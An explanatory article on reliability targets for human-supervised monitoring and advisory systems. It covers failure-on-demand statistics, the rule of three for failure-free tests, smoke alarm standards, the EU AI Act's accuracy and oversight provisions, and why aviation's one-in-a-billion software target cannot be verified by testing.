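# Reliability targets and fault tolerance in human-supervised AI monitoring and advisory systems

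## What a demand for perfect reliability means

A monitoring system watches a process and raises an alarm when it detects signs that something is wrong. An advisory system recommends a judgement or an action to a person, who then decides. Hospitals run software that scans patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Screening clinics use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of approaching aircraft, and AI companies use one AI model to check the actions of another. Reliability engineers study how often such systems fail, how to estimate that rate in advance, and how to limit the harm from a single failure.

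The household smoke alarm is probably the most familiar monitoring system. It sounds a horn when it senses smoke, and whoever hears the horn decides whether to leave the house, look in the kitchen, press the hush button or take out the battery. An age-estimation camera at a supermarket's self-checkout is a similar advisory system. The software flags a customer who looks too young to buy alcohol, and a shop assistant checks the customer's ID and decides whether to allow the sale.

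In engineering, a demand is an occasion when a system has to do its job, such as a fire large enough to set off a smoke alarm. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) found in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* that alarms wired to the mains operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, and battery alarms in 81%, so the pfd was about 0.06 for mains alarms and 0.19 for battery alarms. Smoke alarms are well worth having even with these failure rates, because working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to the NFPA figures in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024).

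The failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, is a more natural measure for a system that works continuously, such as an autopilot. A fire alarm needs both measures, because its misses (fires with no alarm) are counted as a share of demands, while its false alarms are counted per hour of operation. Both measures depend on the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. For example, the same alarm will give more false alarms above a stove than in a bedroom.

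### Four readings of "it must never fail"

People who demand that a system never fail may mean quite different things. The weakest reading is that nobody has seen a failure so far. In the 1990s, as keyhole surgery spread, some surgical teams made this kind of claim, reporting series of patients with no deaths or no complications at all. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that bile ducts do get cut and aeroplanes do crash, though neither should happen. The value of a clean record depends on its length, which the phrase "no failures" leaves out.

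Read literally, the demand is that the probability of failure be exactly zero. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) treat this as a claim that the software is "perfect", free of any defect that could make it fail, and argue that nobody can demonstrate it with certainty. Programs have contained bugs even after very rigorous checking. A mathematical proof covers an abstract program and its written specification, but the system in use is a physical computer, and the specification may misstate what its users need. They do think a high probability of perfection is plausible for extremely simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. Even then, they want the claim stated as a probability and supported by evidence, and they would still test the program. A single realistic test can reveal the sort of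 defect that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had when it went into service, which was certain to destroy the mission.

Language models are far from the simple end of that range. They pick each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that training can make the probability of a harmful answer extremely small, but it is "rarely exactly zero".

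If a task has few enough possible inputs, a model can be tested on all of them. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a measure along these lines, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. The paper warns that testing only a sample of problems can miss isolated gaps in a model's ability. But a perfect score with one wording of a task may not hold with another. On five wordings of the same multiplication task, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had horizons of 0, 10, 6, 0 and 1.

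A more practical reading is that no failure should be expected during the system's lifetime. The number of demands then matters as much as the pfd. If the pfd is p and the system receives T independent demands, the expected number of failures is T × p, and the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^T. Bertolino and Strigini work this out for three hypothetical systems.

| System and lifetime | Demands | Chance of no failure if pfd is 1 in 1,000 | If pfd is 1 in 10 million | If pfd is 1 in a billion |
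|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years, 2 demands a year | 60 | 0.94 | 0.999994 | 0.99999994 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners over 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.698 | 0.9964 |
| Critical system in a car model, 1 million cars over 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

A pfd of one in a thousand is quite good for the reactor system but far too high for the car. The airliner row also shows that the word "expected" is ambiguous. At a pfd of one in ten million, where a demand is a whole flight, the expected number of failures over the fleet's life is 0.36, less than one, but the chance of at least one failure is about 30%. Getting that chance below 10% requires a pfd of roughly three in a hundred million.

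AI services can face a very large number of demands. An adviser that fails on one question in a million and answers ten million a day will fail about ten times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to language models, and notes that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures in use.

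### Misses and false alarms

Many people who buy or regulate alarms instead mean that an alarm must never miss a real event, however many false alarms it gives. This is the only reading that is easy to satisfy. An alarm that sounds all the time has no misses, so its sensitivity (the share of real events that it detects) is 100%, but nobody can learn from it whether there is a fire. Similarly, an alarm that never sounds gives no false alarms. A useless alarm can therefore meet a target that covers only one kind of error, so a sensible target sets a number for both.

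Real systems fall between these extremes, usually because someone has set a threshold. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues show how insisting on zero misses affects adults in the age-check example. They simulated software whose age estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of three years. They set the threshold just above the highest estimate for any under-age person in the test set, so that the software flagged all of them, and then counted how many people aged 18 to 50 it also flagged. With 60 under-age people in the test set, the threshold was 23.4 years and the software flagged about 18% of the adults. With 600 it was 26.9 years and 29%, and with 1,500 it was 25.1 years and 23%. The middle test produced the highest threshold because one simulated teenager received an unusually high estimate. Under a zero-miss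 rule, a single outlier in the test set can therefore determine how many adults are flagged. The rule also does not guarantee that the software will flag the next teenager, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues accept that choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can make the software look more reliable than it is.

The current American standard for smoke alarms, UL 217, covers both missed fires and false alarms. *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, describes how it came about. Tests in 2004 found that the average time to escape a flaming fire had fallen from 17 minutes in the 1970s to three, as flammable foam padding had become much more common in homes. Alarms had to react earlier, but this also makes them more likely to go off during cooking. So the new edition,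 in force since June 2024, contains two tests in which the alarm must detect burning polyurethane foam, one flaming and one smouldering, and a third in which it must stay silent while two hamburger patties broil. In 2016 NIST put 45 older alarms through the new tests, and none passed them all. The new models' added sensitivity doesn't seem to have led to more nuisance alarms. NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* reports that in cooking trials they gave nuisance alarms about as often as the old ones.

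The hamburger test is there for safety as well as comfort, because people who suffer repeated nuisance alarms tend to disable the device, which then misses real fires. According to an NFPA fact sheet drawing on a 2015 report, 46% of alarms that were present in a fire and did not operate had missing or disconnected batteries, and nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. A manufacturer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch the last few fires could well end up with more silent alarms in burning houses. This is a reason to measure the pfd of the whole arrangement, including people, as well as that of the device in the laboratory.

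### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a team has chosen a target for misses and tested the system on n demands without a failure. What can the team conclude about the pfd?

If the true pfd is p, the chance of success on one demand is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent demands all succeed is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a clean run of any length would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out values of p for which the luck required is less than 5%. The largest value that survives, the 95% upper bound, solves

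(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the exact 95% bound is 0.00299, or one failure in 334 demands. After 1,000,000 it is 0.000002996, or one in about 334,000. Ten times as much testing makes the bound about ten times smaller, but the bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), never reaches zero because 0.05^(1/n) is less than 1 for every finite n. A higher confidence level raises the bound, from about 3/n at 95% to about 4.6/n at 99%. Some authors, including Nazeri and colleagues, use a two-sided version, which gives about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

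The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a system that handles 1,000 demands without failure may have a pfd far below 0.003. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, says that regulatory guidance prescribes the rule of three for side effects not seen in the trials, and warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of some of them. The "95%" means that a system with a pfd above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such test runs. It is not the probability that this particular system's pfd lies below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires a belief about the pfd from before the test. Someone who initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely would get almost exactly the same number, but someone with good reason to distrust the developer would not.

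A small sample with no failures does not rule out a worrying failure rate. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitoring and sees no harm among the first 100. The upper bound on the rate of harm is then 3%, which many doctors would find alarming as a true rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to safety tests in which testers send an AI model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. If the model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and if it gives none to 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. Kaur also calculates how often a flawed model would pass. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on the 520-prompt test and a 12% chance on the larger one.

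The difference between observing no errors and having an error rate of zero matters most when the event being detected is rare. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000, where the test has given no false positives in 13,000 people. If the false-positive rate is zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of them do. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as three in 13,000, in which case fewer than 2% do.

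The formula can also be solved for the number of failure-free trials a target requires: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use it to size their test sets, and find that showing a failure probability below 5% takes about 60 trials without a failure, and showing one below 0.2% takes about 1,500. By the same calculation, the most extreme targets, such as those in civil aviation, require more trials than any test could complete in time.

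All of this rests on four assumptions, and in practice each of them can fail.

The tests must be independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, a set of prompts provides about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in such a set, the result supports an upper bound of roughly 1% on its failure rate, instead of 0.3%.

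The demands used in testing must also come from the operational profile. Pressing a smoke alarm's test button a thousand times gives little information about whether it will detect smouldering foam. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test places no limit on failures in use if the failures all involve conditions that occur constantly in real use but almost never in the tests. Bertolino and Strigini regard this as the main weakness of statistical testing, since it is hard to judge whether a test mix resembles the real one. Judging this is even harder for a monitor of rare dangers, because there are few real examples to copy.

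The system has to stay the same. A team that finds and repairs a fault has, strictly speaking, a new system, and must start counting again from zero. AI systems change often, through new model versions, reworded instructions or different connected tools, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer apply after each such change. Even changing a setting can matter, such as "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt and found no harmful answers at a lower temperature and four at a higher one.

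Finally, the bound assumes that someone notices every failure. A paper on medical evidence, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers who meet the phrase "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The assumption is especially shaky for monitoring systems, because a miss triggers no alarm and is recorded only if somebody learns of the danger another way. If the reviewers find only half of the misses, the true bound doubles to about 6/n.

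### Designing for failure

If testing cannot bring the bound to zero, designers have to plan for the failures that remain. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define the terms engineers use for this in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They assume that "systems are never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure", and count a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. They list an unjustifiably high requirement among the possible faults in a specification. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to replace the ageing computers of American air traffic control. Its original specification allowed a complete outage of three seconds a year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes. The project failed at a cost of $1.5 billion, though they attribute this to general organisational incompetence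 and not to this one requirement.

A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive goes wrong. For example, a wrong smoke threshold in an alarm's software is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When smoke arrives and the software classifies the air as clean, the system contains an error. If the horn then stays silent, the alarm has failed. For the household as a whole, the alarm's failure is only a fault, because somebody may still smell the smoke.

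Fault tolerance means keeping the whole system safe when part of it fails. For example, a mains-powered smoke alarm with a backup battery keeps working through a power cut. Fault tolerance usually depends on redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the same job, such as a second alarm in the hallway. Diversity means making the redundant components different so that they are less likely to fail together. NIST used to recommend installing both photoelectric and ionization smoke alarms because photoelectric alarms were better at detecting smouldering fires and ionization alarms were better at detecting flaming ones. Without such differences, a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for the same reason, can undo the benefit of redundancy. For example, a family that removes the battery from one alarm after burning toast may well remove the battery from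 the other.

Redundancy can also hide failures, as Avižienis and colleagues point out. If a spare part takes over without anyone noticing, the system can gradually lose its protection while appearing healthy. For example, the backup battery in the mains-powered alarm may have been flat for a year before a power cut. Designers therefore try to make the system signal when a spare has taken over.

Some failures will still occur, so how a system fails matters. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, like a railway signal that defaults to red when it loses power. Graceful degradation means losing function in planned, visible steps that stay safe, as when a car with an engine fault limits its own speed and lights a warning lamp. In an unsignalled failure, by contrast, the service stops and the user cannot tell. For example, a smoke alarm with a dead sensor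 is silent, just as a working alarm is in clean air.

An advisory system can degrade gracefully by declining to give advice. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a human reviewer instead of inventing a conclusion. That seems right, but a system that hands over every case never gives wrong advice and leaves its supervisor with all the work, which is the same problem as an alarm that always sounds. The share of cases it may hand over therefore needs a target too.

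## How the EU AI Act words its reliability requirements

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets reliability requirements for a very wide range of AI systems. Its most detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and identifying faces at a distance.

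*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that marks possible bleeding in head scans for a radiologist to review. Such software would normally be high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops it the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer.

### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

Article 10 of the European Commission's April 2021 draft required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Read literally, this required the data to be perfect, though it did not apply to the system's output. One of the draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, asked only that the data be "sufficiently" good in view of the system's purpose. But a recital cannot override an article, and the draft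 put breaches of Article 10 in the same top band of fines as banned uses of AI, at up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

Critics objected that nobody could comply with a requirement for data to be error-free and complete. A provider could recheck a random 1,000 labels out of a million and find no mistakes, yet by the rule of three the error rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong labels. Some data have no agreed right answer, as when two radiologists disagree about a shadow on a scan. Removing errors can also do harm, because real hospital records contain gaps and typing mistakes, and a system trained only on clean records may perform poorly on those that have them. "Complete" was also hard to reconcile with EU data protection law, under which organisations should collect no more personal data than they need.

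In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed adding "to the best extent possible". In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring data to be "appropriately vetted for errors" instead. The adopted text mostly follows the governments' wording. It requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The maximum fine for a breach fell to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

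Parliament's wording might have been easier to enforce, since an inspector can ask for a record of the vetting. The adopted wording leaves open whether cost counts in deciding what is possible. It also applies the same standard to training and test data, though errors have different effects in each. If 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a flawless system will appear to fail about 1% of the time, so the provider cannot use that test to demonstrate a much lower failure rate. The same share of wrong labels in training data may do little damage.

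Lawmakers qualified two other absolute phrases in the draft in much the same way.

| Subject | Commission's draft, 2021 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | "free of errors and complete" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| What a human overseer understands (Article 14) | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
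| Errors and faults in use (Article 15) | "resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies" | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" |

### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate the risk from each. It must then reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These measures must ensure that the remaining risk, called the residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

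The phrase comes almost word for word from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which also requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits to patients. Article 9 does not mention benefits, but it does allow systems that will sometimes fail. For example, the provider of the scan software might find that it misses 5% of bleeds, instruct hospitals to have a radiologist read every scan as well, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

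To support that conclusion, the provider must keep records of its analysis and test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Fixing the thresholds in advance prevents the provider from choosing them after seeing the results, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues did in their age-check tests. But the Act does not specify a threshold, a confidence level or a minimum number of test cases.

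The phrase "is judged" also doesn't make clear who does the judging. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does, through a self-assessment called internal control. An independent certification body would assess the scan software, because medical device law requires this for products of that kind.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant largely to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

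The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The quoted words, which were not in the 2021 draft, introduce the engineering idea of a fail-safe system. For scan software the safe state is fairly simple, because radiologists can go back to reading scans unaided, provided the hospital still has enough radiologists.

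Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. This is a weaker requirement than resisting the bias, and a warning in a training course might satisfy it. Experiments, such as those on doctors with a faulty AI adviser, are needed to test whether such warnings change what people do.

The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The Act sets no figure for the share of errors an overseer should catch, the time available for each case or the number of systems one person may watch.

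The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the technology's most likely uses, where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

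The word "separately", which the 2021 draft lacked, matters because two checkers are less likely to confirm the same false match if they work independently. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm about one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's decision and follows it half the time, both will confirm about one in 18. The same blurred photograph may still mislead two people working apart, which is a common-cause failure that the rule does not address.

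### Accuracy and resilience

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. This should help a hospital compare products, but the Act lets the provider choose the metric. If 2% of scans show bleeding, software that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together would expose this problem, but Article 15 names neither.

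A declared figure can also hide how little testing it is based on. Software that missed none of 60 bleeds and software that missed none of 6,000 both have a measured sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5% for the first and 0.05% for the second. Article 15 does not require that bound, though it does require the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

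Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults. It says providers "may" use redundancy, such as a backup or a plan for failing safely, to make a system robust, so using a single model with no backup does not by itself breach the Act. The article does not mention diversity, so two copies of the same model could count as redundancy even though they would tend to miss the same bleeds.

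For systems that keep learning after sale, the provider must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The scan software would run this risk if it learned from reports that radiologists wrote after seeing its markings. The cybersecurity clause is firmer because it omits the qualifier "as possible". Systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, though the technical measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances.

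The Act also provides for failures that these safeguards don't prevent. Providers must collect performance data after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, although problems the system fails to detect may go unnoticed.

### Standards and dates in late 2026

Much of the missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow them. But the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system built to such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Before publication, the Commission checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General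 FAQ*.

The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and the next one, which slides from the Council of the EU give as August 2026. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) counts one published harmonised standard, with the rest still in development. The published standard is on quality management and covers how a provider organises its work. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed the drafts closest to the Act's reliability requirements as unfinished. These drafts cover risk management, human oversight and the quality of data sets. Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026) reports that a draft on bias opened for public comment in October.

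To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts that pass a public enquiry skip the final formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so a weakness that a reviewer spots may stay in the first edition. The process has also drawn complaints about openness, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, called on the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

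The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law in force since July, postponed the requirements and cites the late standards as one reason. The requirements for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, including the scan software, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15 or the "best extent possible" sentence in Article 10.

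A product that reaches the market before the new requirements start to apply to it can generally stay on sale under the old rules until its design changes significantly. The scan software could therefore avoid the new requirements well beyond 2028.

### Whether oversight must be shown to work

The main criticism of this scheme is that it relies on human supervisors without requiring evidence that they catch errors. Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to mitigate risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate, and argue that researchers do not yet understand when oversight is effective. Supervisors can overlook wrong outputs or introduce errors of their own. Badly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

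Their definition assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which suggests a way to prove that oversight works. In the scan example, the software misses 5% of bleeds. If radiologists catch 60% of those misses, the combined miss rate falls to 2%, but if they catch 10%, it falls only to 4.5%. A hospital could estimate the share that radiologists catch by mixing scans with known bleeds that the software had missed into their normal workload. The provider's judgement that the residual risk is acceptable depends on this share, yet no provision expressly requires anyone to measure it.

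A strict regulator or a court could read Articles 9 and 14 together as a duty to test the human overseers as well as the system. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements for high-risk systems, presumably including that one. But the Omnibus counts against this reading because it relaxed employers' duties on AI literacy. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" among their staff. They now have to support its development, and need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but the Act sets no test for either.

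The argument for leaving numerical targets out of the Act is that they belong in standards for each sector. The Act covers both software that reads medical scans and software that ranks job applicants, and no single miss rate would make sense for both, just as no single probability of failure on demand suited both the reactor and the cars in Bertolino and Strigini's comparison. Standards committees can also bring in specialists and revise a number without amending the law. In the nuclear sector, regulators already limit the reliability that an operator may claim for a computer-based safety system.

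This seems right, but the standards now in preparation are mostly not sector-specific. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on accuracy "is not specific to any particular sector", so it is hard to see how it could set a miss rate for head scans. The Omnibus does move towards sector rules. It requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws, and it places AI in machinery largely under machinery law.

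That could eventually produce numbers for medical devices and machines, where regulators and manufacturers have long experience of safety testing. It would help much less with uses such as hiring, which have no comparable product law. A general standard could still help there by requiring providers to measure and publish how many seeded errors the overseers catch, even if it set no pass mark.

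## Aircraft software and the one-in-a-billion target

Civil aviation regulators have set a numerical reliability target. A failure that could bring down an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. The target has a sensible derivation and influences the design of every large airliner, but no practical test could show that software meets it.

### Where the figure comes from

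A 1988 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing", and says that none should be expected during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, converts this aim into a failure rate. Suppose a type of airliner has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Suppose also that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, or 100 in all. If the fleet is to get through its 10 million hours without a catastrophic failure, each of the 100 can have a rate of only about one in a billion hours.

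If all 100 failures in this budget occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life would be one, and the chance of having none would be 37%. The target therefore relies on most of the failures being much rarer than the limit. For a larger fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a single critical system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems. The circular includes the target figure as an aid to engineering judgement.

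### How long a test would take

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a figure by black-box testing, which means giving a program inputs and checking its outputs without looking at its internals. Software does not wear out, so any bug is there from the start, and the program fails when an input triggers it. Because those inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures can be treated as random events with a constant rate.

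Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a required failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then 10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9), or about 10^10 hours. If testers run n copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10^10 / n hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
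| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because a test that stops at its first failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. Fault-tolerant flight systems are also expensive, so testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

A requirement of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour, but even the looser requirement is impractical to verify by testing. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the software running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 passenger aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. Rushby puts the practical limit of this kind of testing at a failure probability of about one in 10,000.

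### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

Developers usually test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again, and failures gradually become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict how reliable the program will be after further repairs. If the curve were trustworthy, a team could perhaps claim to meet the 10^-9 target without testing for a million years.

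Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time and recorded each program's failure probability per input as they went. One program's failure probability fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To meet the mission target, its failure probability per input must be below about 2.8 × 10^-15. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. A team can only repair a bug after finding it, however, and the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between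 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve holds perfectly at failure rates far lower than any in the data.

Testing finds the frequent bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to appear, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

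Repairs can also introduce new bugs, though most reliability growth models assume they don't. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure, which brings back the original problem of how long such testing takes.

### Systems that are called on rarely

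Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs during a mission and can be tested on them quickly, which may be testable even at 10^-9. Their calculation depends on the number of inputs per mission, not on hours as such. The expected test time is roughly that number, multiplied by the time needed to test one input, divided by the permitted failure probability.

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, as before. One with an input every hour needs 32 years, one with an input every day needs 16 months, and one with an input every month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli caution that designers cannot slow down a flight-control system to make it testable, and that programs that run less often usually take longer to process each input. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

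That last condition is the hardest for an advisory system to meet. Many advisory systems do receive few inputs, since a doctor might consult one only a few times a day. But if an expert needed ten minutes to judge each test answer, the 16 months of testing for a system used once a day would become about 7,900 years. The exception is therefore most useful when a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for the tasks on which people tend to want AI advice.

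### What a failure-free record supports

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the position of someone who has watched a system run without failure and wants to know what to believe about its future. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the result is simple. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive a further t hours is

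t0 / (t0 + t).

A system that has run without failure has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again before it fails. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first.

An observer with a favourable prior can reach a stronger conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that needs an even chance of surviving a million hours, but that the team will test for only 1,000. To conclude that the system meets this target, the observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins, because the test adds almost no evidence.

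A developer's record provides only limited evidence that a new product will meet its reliability target. Suppose a company has used the same method on n earlier projects, and every product met its target. Starting from no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will also meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves a one in 12 chance that the product will fall short. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that somebody knows the ten earlier products met a target of 10^-9 and that the new one resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a measure of similarity that would settle whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

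Combining the two kinds of evidence is better than relying on either alone. An observer can use the company's record as the prior and then update it with a long failure-free test. But Littlewood and Strigini expect no dramatic improvement, because both kinds of evidence are weak compared with the claim.

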